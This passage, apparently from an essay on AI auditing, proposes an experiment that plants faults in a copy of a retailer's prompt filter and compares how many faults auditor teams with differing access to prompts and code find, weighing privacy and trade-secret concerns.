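For the retailer's filter, the organisers could plant 40 faults in a copy of the system filled with invented prompts. They might raise a threshold without a ticket, switch off the redactor for a week or let one source of documents bypass the filter. One team would get documents, settings and scores, a second would also get redacted prompts, and a third would get the full text. If the team with the least access found 20 faults and the team with the most found 32, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance,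 but finding 5 and 8 out of only ten faults would be very weak evidence that access mattered.

If all three teams find a type of fault equally often, supporters of wide access should concede that assessors don't need it to find that type. Privacy officers should accept that assessors need prompt text if the teams with text find serious faults that the other team misses, but they could still insist on redaction if the team with redacted prompts does as well as the team with full text. Companies worried about trade secrets could run the same comparison with and without access to code. All of them would want the organisers to count each team's false findings and the sensitive records it opened, because finding a few more faults may not justify exposing many such records.
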